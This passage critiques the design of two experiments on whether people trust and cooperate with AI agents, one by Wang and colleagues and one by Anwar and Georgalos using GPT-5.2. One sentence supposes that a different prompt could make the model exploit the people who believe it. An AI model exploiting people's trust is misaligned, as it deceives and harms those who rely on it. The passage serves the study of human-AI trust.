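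Researchers could isolate the effect of reliability by using the same agent and messages and having the computer randomly override some of the agent's promised actions. They could vary how often this happened and whether people met the same agent again. Wang and colleagues used a new partner in every round, so their results don't show how quickly a person would stop believing a particular machine or whether an apology could restore trust.

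Anwar and Georgalos tested only one model with one set of instructions, and GPT-5.2's cooperative opening was part of the treatment. Another prompt could make the same model exploit the people who believe it. They also didn't ask participants what they expected the AI to do, so the experiment can't show whether conversation worked by changing those expectations or by making people want to cooperate.
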